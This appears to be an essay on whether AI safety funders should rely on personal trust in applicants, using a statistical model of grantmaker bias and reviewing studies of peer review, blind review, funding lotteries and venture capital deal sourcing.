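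Trust also saves time, as Mowshowitz found at SFF, and grantmakers' time is scarce. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. Hazell spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, where he regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. (He was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.)

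The knowledge has to be relevant to the work, though. Tomas, the invented chip engineer, goes climbing with his grantmaker, who knows a lot about how careful he is on a climb but little about whether he can design an experiment. Funders can also learn how someone works without being their friend. One forum commenter cited a meta-analysis in which ability tests, work trials and structured interviews predicted job performance better than reference checks or peer ratings did. A funder could pay Mei for a two-week trial and learn some of what a colleague would know.

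### Why is a promising project still looking for money?

A funder without private information faces adverse selection, because the projects still looking for money are disproportionately ones that better-informed funders have turned down. In 2023, Linch Zhang of the LTFF gave anonymized examples, with some details changed. An academic presented a line of research as new, but a respected scientist in a neighboring field told Zhang that it was common there. Another applicant sounded smart and had a promising project, but had already taken a research grant from the fund and produced neither results nor an explanation. After hearing rumors about a third applicant, Zhang investigated and rejected a good-looking proposal because of doubts about the applicant's integrity.

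Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects on Zhang's list. Some donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it. In several of these cases, the LTFF had already turned the project down.

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* warns new grantmakers about the winner's curse: if other funders could have paid for a project, your money matters only when all of them declined, and they may have known something you don't. The post recommends asking them.

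Zhang's cases are good evidence that private information matters, but weaker evidence for funding friends. The fund mostly got its information by asking an expert, contacting another funder or checking its own files, which it could also do for a stranger. The information could also mislead. Zhang once worried about an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later became reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

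A commenter on Zhang's examples objected to funders sharing such judgments privately. The commenter thought a funder should say so publicly if someone had faked data, but should let other funders judge for themselves whether work seemed weak. Zhang partly agreed, and thought funders should not tell each other that a proposal had fallen below their bar, but still wanted them to share concerns about character, as well as expert opinions that another funder might not think to seek.

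### How can a fair funder prefer people it knows?

Suppose a grantmaker receives applications from two equally able groups, people with a personal tie to her and strangers. Each applicant has a true quality that she can't see. In both groups, quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so an applicant with a quality of 1 is better than about 84% of the others.

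The grantmaker sees only a signal, which is the applicant's true quality plus a random error. The error also has mean 0, but its variance is 0.5 for people she knows and 2 for strangers, because she has much more to go on when she has worked with someone. She shouldn't take any signal at face value, since a very high one probably includes some luck. Her best estimate is

expected quality = signal / (1 + variance of the error).

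She therefore divides an acquaintance's signal by 1.5 and a stranger's by 3 to estimate their quality. She funds everyone whose expected quality is at least 1, the point at which a grant does as much good as her other uses for the money. This means she funds the 11.0% of acquaintances with a signal of at least 1.5, but only the 4.2% of strangers with a signal of at least 3.

If half the grantmaker's applicants were acquaintances, about 73% of her grants would go to them, even though she doesn't favor them and holds everyone to the same standard. The exact numbers don't mean much, because nobody has measured how noisy these signals are in AI safety.

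Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because of what you infer from their group about them, or about how reliable your evidence is, without any wish to favor or harm the group. *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (Cornell and Welch, 1996) reaches a similar result for hiring. In its model, the groups are equally good and employers have no preference between them, but employers can judge applicants from their own group more accurately. An employer who picks the best prospect from a large pool will therefore probably choose someone who shares their background.

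The gap widens as the grantmaker raises its bar. With the bar at 0.5, it funds acquaintances at 1.4 times the rate of strangers. The ratio is 2.7 with the bar at 1 and about 7 at 1.5. A fund that raises its bar because donations have fallen, as the LTFF did in 2023, may therefore cut funding for strangers more sharply than for acquaintances without anyone intending it.

Strangers are still at a disadvantage, and the grantmaker misses good applicants. About 16% of applicants in each group have a true quality of at least 1. She funds about half of these applicants in the group she knows, but only about one in six among the strangers. She could fix some of this by getting another equally noisy but independent opinion on every stranger, such as a review by an expert who had never met them. She would then fund 7.9% of strangers instead of 4.2%.

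The model also gives a rough estimate of how much another funder's refusal should matter. Suppose Mei's signal is exactly 3, so she just reaches the bar, and the grantmaker then hears that another funder with the same bar has rejected her. If that funder knew Mei as well as the grantmaker knows her own acquaintances, Mei's expected quality falls from 1 to 0.67. If that funder knew Mei no better than the grantmaker does, her expected quality falls only to 0.91. Another forum commenter had heard that new projects without personal connections to the big funders never get started because everyone asks why nobody else has funded them. Often the other funders knew very little about such projects, so their refusals are only a very weak reason to say no.

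### What changes if the grantmaker favors her friends?

Now suppose the grantmaker likes the people she knows, and this adds a bonus to their signals that she doesn't notice and so doesn't correct for. The table shows the effect of two sizes of bonus.

| Applicants | Signal needed | Share funded | Average quality of those funded | Expected quality of the weakest funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.0 | 4.2% | 1.23 | 1.00 |
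| Acquaintances, no bonus | 1.5 | 11.0% | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Friends, bonus of 0.3 | 1.2 | 16.4% | 1.23 | 0.80 |
| Friends, bonus of 0.5 | 1.0 | 20.7% | 1.13 | 0.67 |

With a bonus of 0.5, she funds about a fifth of her friends. The weakest friend she funds has an expected quality of only 0.67, and she would have turned down a stranger at that level.

Outside observers would struggle to detect a bonus for insiders from acceptance rates alone, because the rates would differ even without one. The usual remedy is to compare people with similar qualifications. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of comparing loan approvals for Black and white applicants after adjusting for credit score, income and savings. But this fails if the lender knows something relevant that the researcher doesn't, and the defense of trust-based funding in AI safety rests entirely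 on that kind of private knowledge.

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at results instead, an approach researchers call the outcome test. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains it with loans. If a bank applies one standard to everyone, the Black borrowers it accepts should repay as often as the white ones. If they repay more often, the bank has probably been accepting only exceptionally safe Black applicants. The earlier proposal to compare a funder's weakest grants to friends with its weakest grants to strangers applies the same test.

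Researchers usually see only average results, though, not the results for people who barely qualified. Simoiu and colleagues imagine police officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches then find contraband on 75% of the white drivers searched but only 50% of the Black drivers. The officers seem to search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same rule to everyone.

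Averages are just as misleading for the grantmaker. Without a bonus, the acquaintances she funds average 1.39 and the strangers 1.23, so a critic might accuse her of holding strangers to a lower standard. With a bonus of 0.3, the two averages are the same, and she could cite them as proof of fairness even though she holds acquaintances to a clearly lower standard. Only the last column of the table gives the right answer in every row.

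There are few marginal grants to study. If each group had 1,000 applicants and friends got a bonus of 0.5, only about 33 friends and 13 strangers would have an expected quality within 0.1 of the weakest person funded in their group. Even if we could measure the true quality of those 46 people, the gap between the groups would be only about 1.3 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), too small to rule out luck. Simoiu and colleagues developed a method that estimates the two standards directly, but they tested it on 4.5 million traffic stops, while the LTFF received only hundreds of applications in a whole year.

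A fund that scores its applicants could run a limited test for favoritism toward friends. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) compares candidates in neighboring positions, since an unbiased ranker should not place someone above a person she expects to do better. If strangers ranked just below friends kept outperforming them, the fund was probably ranking its friends too high. The test needs results for both neighbors, so it works only where the fund supported both, and it could still miss a small bias.

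### Should the friend make the decision?

In the model, a grantmaker who favors her acquaintances can still do better than recusal, the usual remedy for favoritism. If all grants are the same size, her results can be measured by adding up how far each grantee's quality is above or below the bar of 1. For every 1,000 acquaintances who apply, the total is about 44 if she gives them no bonus and about 26 if her bonus is 0.5. If she withdraws and says nothing about them, and a colleague judges them as strangers, the total is only about 10.

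So a biased grantmaker who knows the applicants can do better than a fair one who doesn't. In this example, she does better until her bonus reaches about 0.67. This is a stronger argument for letting friends take part than the one in Karnofsky's essay, because it holds even with some favoritism.

But the best result comes from the LTFF's 2022 default, under which the friend acts only as a reference and a colleague decides, if the colleague also lowers their estimate to account for the friendship. The colleague has to guess how much to lower it, and if the friend describes only the good parts, the estimate may still include the bonus.

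### What if everyone trusts the same people?

References are most useful when they are independent. Suppose two people vouch for an applicant, each with an error variance of 1. If their errors are unrelated, averaging their opinions halves the variance to 0.5, the figure for acquaintances in the model. But if both formed their opinion by talking to the same former supervisor, the variance of the average is still 1.

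A grantmaker who doesn't realize this will treat the evidence as twice as strong as it is. She will still fund applicants with a signal of 1.5 or higher, but their expected quality at the cutoff is 0.75, not 1. She will fund 14.4% of such applicants. The outcome test would show that she was too easy on people from her own network, even though she gives no one a bonus and may never have met the applicants. Asking each referee where their information comes from might help, but telling her to favor her friends less wouldn't.

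Funders can try to avoid this by choosing grantmakers with different contacts. Habryka said the LTFF had explicitly picked his team's members for their non-overlapping networks, and that he was the only one living in the Bay Area full time. Funders can lose some of this benefit by sharing information with each other. Zhang, who favored more sharing, acknowledged that closely coordinated grantmakers might be more likely to make the same mistakes.

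Personal trust also becomes harder to rely on as a community grows. *money taste dealflow hustle trust*, an essay on AI safety philanthropy, says that the community began with a lot of mutual trust because it was small, weird, demanding and socially interwoven. It predicts that this probably won't scale, and that a shortage of trust will slow the spending of new money. In a community of 200 people, a grantmaker may have worked with most of the applicants. In a community of 20,000, she will have to rely on other people's opinions of them, and each person who passes on a recommendation may inflate it.

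### Why would a good stranger bother to apply?

In the model, an applicant with a true quality of 2, better than about 98% of the people in either group, has a 76% chance of a grant if the grantmaker knows her and a 24% chance if not. If each application takes 20 hours, strangers collectively spend about 480 hours for each grant they win, and acquaintances spend about 180.

Some people respond by putting little effort into applying. In the thread *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a researcher who posted work online explained why they weren't on the LTFF's list of grantees. They had applied once, without much effort because they didn't need the money, and had no references because they knew few people in the research community. They were about to apply seriously, still without references. A fund manager looking back would see one weak application from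 a stranger and have little reason to suspect that a better one was possible.

If the best strangers stop applying, the grantmaker will correctly see that the strangers who still apply are worse on average. Suppose their average quality falls to -0.5. A stranger will then need a signal of 4 instead of 3 to get a grant, and the applicant with a quality of 2 will have an 8% chance, down from 24%. Her work is just as good, but a fair funder now has a sound statistical reason to doubt her, so the next person like her has even less reason to apply.

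### What can a first grant teach?

So far the model treats each grant as a single decision. But a funder can give a stranger a small grant, see how it goes and renew it, so the first grant also gives the funder information about them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a similar choice using a Fortune 500 company's records of applicants for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the company's human screeners with two algorithms for deciding whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher.

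About 10% of the people the human screeners chose got the job. The figure would have been an estimated 32% for the cautious algorithm and 27% for the exploring one. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the screeners' choices, 4.2% of the cautious algorithm's and 24.3% of the exploring one's. The exploring algorithm therefore did slightly worse than the cautious one at picking people who would get the job, but it did much better than the screeners and chose far more people from groups the company had rarely interviewed.

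These are partly estimates. Nobody knows what would have happened to applicants the company never interviewed, so their outcomes were inferred from similar applicants who did get interviews. Other methods gave results in the same direction. The measure of success was also the company's own decision to hire, which is made within weeks or months. The screeners didn't know the applicants either, so the study provides little evidence about whether personal knowledge helps.

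The same logic changes the grantmaker's decision in the model. Suppose she learns a person's true quality from a first grant and can then make one more grant of the same size. Tomas and Mei both have an expected quality of 0.8, so she loses 0.2 on average by funding either of them once. But she is much less sure about Mei, who is therefore more likely to turn out excellent. The option to renew is worth 0.24 on average for Mei and 0.14 for Tomas, so only Mei is worth a first grant.

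If the grantmaker applied this rule to everyone, she would lower her bar to 0.77 for strangers and 0.84 for people she knows. She would fund 9.0% of strangers and 15.2% of acquaintances, so acquaintances would be 1.7 times as likely to be funded, instead of 2.7 times. An outcome test on the first grants would make her appear to favor strangers, because the weakest strangers she funded would be worse than the weakest acquaintances. A researcher would also have to count the renewals before drawing that conclusion.

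If results take a decade and experts can't agree on them, as defenders of funding based on personal trust argue, a grantmaker learns little from a first grant. But a year is usually long enough to find out whether someone finishes things, responds to criticism and reports failures honestly. A colleague is supposed to know these things, so a first grant can partly make up for not knowing the applicant personally.

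AI safety funders have made some grants partly to learn whether an approach could work. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says that its team, then working under the LTFF, was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were skeptical of that kind of communication. The team has kept funding him. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MATS was a similar small bet. Funders tend to remember their successes, so these two cases don't show how often such bets succeed.

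A funder that never makes grants to people outside its network may never discover that it has misjudged them. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a series of firms that each hire one worker and share what they learn. The firms are unprejudiced and the two groups of workers are equally skilled, but firms have to learn from past hires how to interpret each group's credentials. If early results happen to make the smaller group look bad, firms stop hiring from it, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the error. Even a slight difference in the groups' sizes often leads to this. The equivalent in AI safety would be funders giving up on traditional academics after a few disappointing grants.

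Komiyama and Noda find that a temporary subsidy for hiring from the neglected group fixes the problem, and that it can end once firms have enough data. They are less sure about requiring firms to interview at least one minority finalist, because this can push out a better candidate, though a temporary rule does less harm. A funder could similarly reserve some first grants for people nobody on its staff knows, and stop once it can judge their applications about as well as those from people its staff know.

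A trial grant to a stranger works only if the funder is willing to stop. *Exploration for Human Capital*, a study of the job market for MBA graduates, found that uncertainty about a candidate's fit with an industry made firms less likely to hire, especially where firing and replacing people was expensive. Firms valued trial periods because they could learn more before committing. A grantmaker who feels that a first grant obliges her to keep paying someone's salary risks a lot of money by funding a stranger. She can reduce that risk by telling the grantee at the start that the grant lasts six months and what she will need to see before renewing it.

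## What do studies of science funding show about reviewers who know the applicants?

Scientific reviewers usually favor people close to them, but they can also be better judges of those people's work. In the largest study of grants, reviewers' better judgment slightly outweighed their favoritism. But in Spain, professors who judged their own former students and co-authors promoted weaker researchers. Science is a good place to study the question because public funders keep records of the people they reject, and publications give a rough measure of how everyone's work turned out.

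### Sweden's medical fellowships

In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council had 20 postdoctoral fellowships for 114 applicants. It refused to show the reviewers' scores to Wennerås and Wold, two scientists at Göteborg University, until a court ruled that the scores were public documents. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) compares the scores with the applicants' publications.

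Five reviewers had rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's record in "impact points", which reflect how often scientists cite the journals the applicant published in. A paper in *Nature* earned 25 points. They also adjusted for sex, nationality, education, field, university, committee and several other factors.

About one applicant in eight had a tie to a committee member. These applicants scored 0.22 points higher for competence than others of the same sex with the same record. An applicant without a tie needed 67 more impact points to make up the difference, which is more than the average applicant's total of 40. The 67-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 105, but the advantage was about as large as the one men had over women.

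The council's rules barred members from scoring applicants they had ties to, so the extra points came from the other members. Wennerås and Wold thought these members were raising the scores they gave to compensate. Recusal therefore didn't remove the advantage, which matters for AI safety funders that rely on recusal rules.

The study can't show that the advantage was undeserved, though. Only about 14 applicants had ties, and they had better publication records on average. They may also have been better in ways that impact points don't measure. The statistical model explained a little under half of the variation in competence scores, so such differences could account for much of the rest.

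Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on later Swedish applications in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008). Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still got a bonus of about 15%, but the finding about sex reversed, with women scoring about 10% higher than comparable men. Sandstrom (2011) points out that both studies relied on committee members to report their own conflicts. Applicants with undeclared ties would have been counted as having none, which would probably make the measured advantage too small.

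Later work has mostly followed up the finding about applicants' sex. Holst and Hägg (2017), in *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*, updated the 1997 study at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, but examined applicants' sex and origin, not their ties to reviewers.

### How Li separated knowledge from bias

The most careful work on this question is Danielle Li's study of the NIH's grants for medical research. Li also co-wrote the hiring study discussed earlier. The detailed figures below come from *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a draft of the article she published in 2017.

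A reviewer may favor research like her own because she thinks her field is the one that matters. Li quotes a reviewer's advice that a neurotoxicologist on a panel thinks "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." But the neurotoxicologist also knows which neurotoxicology is good. Either her preference or her knowledge could lead a panel to fund more neurotoxicology, so a higher success rate for neurotoxicology applicants doesn't prove bias.

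Li's solution was to look at strong and weak applications separately. Suppose a panel funds 30% of strong applications and 10% of weak ones when the work is unrelated to any reviewer's. If the figures for related work are 40% and 20%, the panel is giving every related applicant the same boost, which is bias. If they are 40% and 5%, it is telling good work from bad more accurately, which is expertise. Both can happen at once. In simplified form, she estimated

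chance of funding = *a* + *b* × related + *c* × quality + *d* × related × quality,

where *b* measures bias and *d* measures expertise.

Li needed a measure of quality that also covered rejected applications. She studied R01 grants, which average $1.7 million. The NIH expects such strong preliminary results for these grants that scientists often apply with the research nearly finished, and publish it whether or not they win. Li matched each application's title to papers the applicant published within a year of the review, then counted how often other scientists cited them. A year is usually too short for the grant itself to have produced the papers.

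She checked this by comparing applications that received the same score at the same meeting. Some were funded and others weren't, because NIH institutes have different budgets and therefore different cutoffs. The funded ones did not have more citations than the unfunded ones, so the grants didn't seem to be inflating her measure.

She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This measures how close their research topics are, not whether they are friends. The NIH's conflict rules already excluded reviewers with closer ties, such as co-authors.

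A simple comparison would still have been misleading, because reviewers cite good scientists more often. Li therefore relied on the difference between permanent members of NIH committees, who serve for four years, and temporary ones. Permanent members have more influence because they typically give the first assessment of eight to ten applications, against one or two for a temporary member, and they attend every discussion. But the two groups have similar research records, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

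Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by reviewers with different amounts of influence. For example, a permanent member might have cited one applicant and a temporary member another. The two should be about equally good, and Li found that such applicants had nearly identical records and applications on average. If those cited by permanent members are funded more often, the likely reason is that permanent members have more say.

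### What did Li find?

The study covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, of which 21.4% were funded on average. Before any adjustment, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding. Adjusting for the applicant's past record reduced this to 1.5 points, and comparing only applicants related to the same total number of reviewers reduced it to 0.7. Nearly four fifths of the apparent advantage therefore came from differences between the applicants.

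Li attributed 0.5 percentage points of related applicants' funding advantage to bias, about as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees were also better at recognizing quality in related work. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 percentage points for an applicant related to a temporary member, and by 1.09 for one related to a permanent member.

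Li calculated which applications each committee would have funded if it had treated applicants related to permanent members as unrelated. The funding decision would have changed for about 2,500 applications. The new set of grants would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications, so the committees' knowledge had improved their choices slightly more than their bias had worsened them.

The published article, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), says that the benefits of reviewers' expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of their bias. Among applications for new projects, a related permanent member raised the chances of the best quarter by 1.9 percentage points and lowered those of the worst quarter by 0.8. For scientists who had never had an NIH grant, the group that most resembles outsiders, the estimates were too noisy to show whether a related reviewer helped.

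Li compared keeping related reviewers' influence with removing it. A committee that kept their knowledge and corrected for their bias would have done better than either, so the comparison doesn't show that the bias was harmless. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also worried about people who never apply. A student from a minority group or a rural college might see a "very clubby" field and choose another career, and that loss would not appear in her data.

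Citations are also an imperfect measure. If a whole field overrates its famous scientists, their papers will get more citations, and the committees that favored them will appear to have judged well. Li recognized that this could make her underestimate bias. Her comparison of permanent and temporary members reduces the problem, because the applicants related to each are equally well known, but it can't correct for preferences that reviewers share with the scientists who cite the work.

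Ties to reviewers also explained little of the difference between good and bad committees. At the median committee, a one-standard-deviation increase in an application's quality raised its chance of funding by about 6%, compared with about 13% at a strong committee. In the worst quarter or so of committees, better applications were less likely to win. A funder might gain more by identifying its worst committees than by tightening its conflict-of-interest rules.

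### Professors promoted by lottery-drawn committees

From 2002 to 2006, anyone in Spain who wanted to become an associate or full professor had to pass a national competition. Officials drew the judges by lot from the eligible professors in each discipline, so whether a candidate faced their old adviser was a matter of luck. This made the competitions an unusually clean natural experiment.

Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues used these draws in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015). Candidates were considerably more likely to succeed when the lottery put someone they knew on the committee. This was true for strong ties, such as a doctoral adviser, co-author or colleague, and for weaker ones.

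Researchers who won promotion with a strong tie on the committee went on to publish less than other successful candidates, but those with a weaker tie did at least as well as the rest. This suggests that distant acquaintances mostly gave the committee information about candidates, while advisers and close collaborators mostly acted out of loyalty.

The result for strong ties is stronger evidence of favoritism than it may seem. As in the earlier model of a grantmaker, the acquaintances a fair judge picks should do better on average than the strangers she picks, so when connected winners do worse, favoritism is the most likely explanation. The main gap in the evidence is that publications don't measure teaching, which a committee might reasonably value and a candidate's colleague might know about.

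Bagues, Zinovyeva and Mauro Sylos-Labini later studied a similar lottery in Italy, in *Connections in scientific committees and applicants' self-selection* (2019). Potential candidates were less likely to apply when the draw put a colleague or co-author on their committee, probably because they could find out privately that their chances were poor and avoid an embarrassing failure. Those who did apply got more favorable evaluations from the people they knew, but ignoring the candidates who didn't apply would have made this advantage look 29% larger than it was. A funder's insiders may likewise have a high success rate partly because friends tell them when not to apply.

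### Do editors favor their colleagues?

Journal editors have as much opportunity as grantmakers to help their friends. *Networks and productivity* (2014), by Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons, tests whether they do, using more than 50,000 articles from 30 economics and finance journals. It compares how much an editor's university colleagues published in the journal during the editor's tenure with how much they published there in other years.

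Brogaard and his co-authors found that a journal editor's university colleagues published about twice as many papers in the journal while he was editor. Those papers received significantly more citations than others in the journal, even excluding self-citations and citations from the same journal. The researchers concluded that editors were using their connections to choose better papers.

This is good evidence that the editors weren't mainly publishing bad work by their friends, but they may still have held friends to a lower standard. They might have published excellent papers by colleagues that they would otherwise have missed, plus a few weak ones that they would have rejected from a stranger. Only an outcome test on the weakest accepted papers would show whether the standard was lower.

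Colleagues may also have sent the editor their best work because they trusted him to read it fairly. The journal would then have benefited from the connection even if he had judged every paper by the same standard.

### Experts can be harsher on their own subject

Closeness can have the opposite effect when reviewers don't know whose work they are reading. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) describes a grant competition that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran at a leading research university. Each of 142 evaluators reviewed 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, without seeing the applicants' names.

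In a study by Boudreau and his colleagues, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The researchers thought this was because experts notice more problems in work they know well. Evaluators also marked down highly novel proposals, which is a concern for any funder that hopes to find unusual ideas through expert review. They scored the proposals before anyone had done the research, so we can't tell from the scores whether the experts were right to be hard on work in their own areas.

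Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, where reviewers could see the authors' names. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is important. The study measured closeness by counting the steps between reviewer and author in the network of people who have written papers together. Each step closer was associated with a score about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4.

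Even among reviewers with no close connection to the author, distant reviewers gave higher scores than very distant ones, although neither group had an obvious reason to do the author a favor. Teplitskiy and his colleagues suggest that scientists in different networks belong to different schools of thought and disagree about what good research looks like. If so, removing the author's closest friends from the panel would leave much of the bias in place, so a funder would also have to recruit reviewers from other networks.

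Editors chose the reviewers, so this was not a randomized experiment, and the study didn't track what happened to the manuscripts. Closer reviewers may have seen merit that others missed.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Tie between reviewer and applicant | Effect on the decision | How the favored work turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wennerås and Wold | Conflict that a committee member declared | Higher scores | Not measured |
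| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | More funding | Slightly better overall |
| Zinovyeva and Bagues | Adviser, co-author or colleague | More promotions | Worse |
| Zinovyeva and Bagues | Weaker tie | More promotions | As good or better |
| Brogaard and colleagues | Same university as the editor | About twice as many papers | More citations |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Similar subject, names hidden | Lower scores | Not measured |
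| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Close in the co-author network | Higher scores | Not measured |

In every study where reviewers knew who the applicants were, applicants with closer ties to reviewers got better decisions. The studies differ mostly on whether those applicants deserved them, and the type of tie explains much of the difference. A reviewer who has cited someone's papers knows the work and owes the author nothing. A doctoral adviser knows the candidate even better, but she has put years of effort into the candidate, whose success affects her own reputation.

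Incentives probably matter too. Readers can see which papers an editor published, and a run of bad ones would be embarrassing. But Spanish committee members served on temporary panels, and few people would have traced a disappointing professor's promotion back to them years later. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

### What happens when reviewers can't see the names?

If knowing the applicant causes the bias, the obvious remedy is to hide applicants' names. Comparing organizations that hide names with those that don't gives only weak evidence of the effect, because the organizations may differ in other ways. In a survey of the experiments, revised in January 2026, Boudreau writes that peer review has had only "limited causal investigation."

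In *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations*, Uchida (2025) randomly chose which of 245 reviewers could see author lists, then randomly assigned each of 657 submitted papers to two reviewers who could see the names and two who couldn't. Hiding the names helped early-career applicants and those from institutions outside the top 20.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran a similar trial at a computer science conference, described in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017). Seeing the names multiplied reviewers' odds of recommending a paper by 1.63 if it had a famous author, 1.58 if it came from a top university and 2.10 if it came from a top company. If a reviewer who couldn't see the names had a 30% chance of recommending a paper, seeing a famous author's name would raise that chance to about 41%.

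The effect can be much larger for a single well-known person. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate, and varied which author's name, if any, they saw. The share of reviewers who recommended rejection was 23% when they saw only the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only the associate's. The study used one paper, so the exact numbers may not apply to others.

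Grant applications are harder to anonymize than papers because they describe the applicant's earlier work and laboratory. Richard Nakamura and colleagues tried anonymizing 1,200 NIH applications in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes* (2021). White scientists' applications scored better than similar applications from Black scientists. Removing identifying details cut the gap by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, by lowering the white scientists' scores. It had no effect on the Black scientists' scores. Reviewers could still sometimes guess who the applicants were.

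These trials measured the effects of prestige and race, not personal ties, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers who are friends with applicants. An applicant's close friends are also the reviewers most likely to recognize an anonymized proposal.

Hiding names also removes useful information, and how much depends on what the reviewer knows. The NIH reviewers' advantage came largely from knowing the subject, and a neurotoxicologist can recognize good neurotoxicology without knowing who wrote it. A grantmaker who relies on having watched someone work for two years would lose nearly all the information she uses. She could first score the proposal without the name, then see the name and record any change in her score. Her colleagues could then see how many of her grants depended on who the applicant was.

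### Should funders draw lots?

Some scientists want to award research grants by a lottery like the one ConcernedEAs proposed, drawn after reviewers have removed the worst proposals. Supporters say this would save researchers thousands of hours of writing applications and reduce the influence of reviewers' prejudices.

How much this matters depends on how well reviewers can rank good proposals. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after adjusting for the scientist's record. But Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the data, keeping only grants that scored in the top fifth, and found that the scores barely predicted productivity (*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, 2016).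 Reviewers seem able to tell good proposals from mediocre ones but much less able to rank the best.

In a rough calculation, using a lottery to limit favoritism lowers the average quality of funded applications. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, reviewers' errors also have variance 1, and the funder can support one application in ten. Average quality is 1.24 if it funds the top-scoring tenth and 0.99 if it draws lots among the top-scoring fifth.

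Suppose a reviewer unconsciously adds 0.5 to her impression of a friend. The friend's chance is 17.7% if the funder takes the top tenth and 15.6% in the lottery, compared with 10% for a stranger. The lottery reduces the friend's advantage by about a quarter and average quality by about a fifth. Bias can still help a friend get into the draw, and the lottery removes its effect only after that. If reviewers are worse at ranking the top proposals than this calculation assumes, as Fang and his colleagues found, the loss of quality would be smaller.

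The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). They contacted 325 applicants and 126 replied. Of those, 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% didn't. Opinion was almost evenly split on using lotteries for other grants, with 40% in favor and 37% against. People who had won a grant were more supportive.

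The draw in a funding lottery could help show whether lotteries produce better or fairer research funding, which opinions don't show. Winners and losers should be equally good on average, so a funder could measure what its grants achieved by following both groups. If it also recorded which applicants its reviewers knew, it could check whether the winners they knew did worse than the winners they didn't. Because both kinds of applicant would have the same chance in the draw, any gap in results would come from how the reviewers chose who entered it.

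## What do studies of venture capital and lending show?

In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, in which investors buy stakes in young companies and expect a few huge successes to pay for many failures. He thought the case for risky bets was even stronger in philanthropy, because a philanthropist doesn't have to make a profit or justify each project to a wide audience. Venture capitalists rely heavily on people they know, and they usually find out within about ten years which bets paid off. Banks find out sooner, when borrowers repay or default on their loans.

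The results are mixed. Indian loan officers lent more successfully to people from their own religious or caste group, and well-connected venture capital firms do better than others. But investors who team up with people like themselves do worse, and founders who happen to meet more investors are more likely to raise money, even when their ideas are no better.

### How do investors find companies?

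Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms. On average, a firm considered about 100 companies for each one it invested in. The table shows where the completed deals came from and compares firms that had taken an above-median share of their companies public (an initial public offering, or IPO) with those below the median.

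| Source of the deal | All firms | More IPOs | Fewer IPOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional network | 31% | 30% | 33% |
| The firm's own search | 28% | 29% | 28% |
| Another investor | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| The company's managers got in touch | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| A company the firm already owned part of | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Analysis of data | 2% | 3% | 1% |

59% of deals came through some kind of contact, and only one in ten began with a company approaching the venture capital firm. The more successful firms used almost the same mix of sources as the others. Gompers and colleagues suggest that the type of source may matter less than people claim, or that the successful firms have better contacts.

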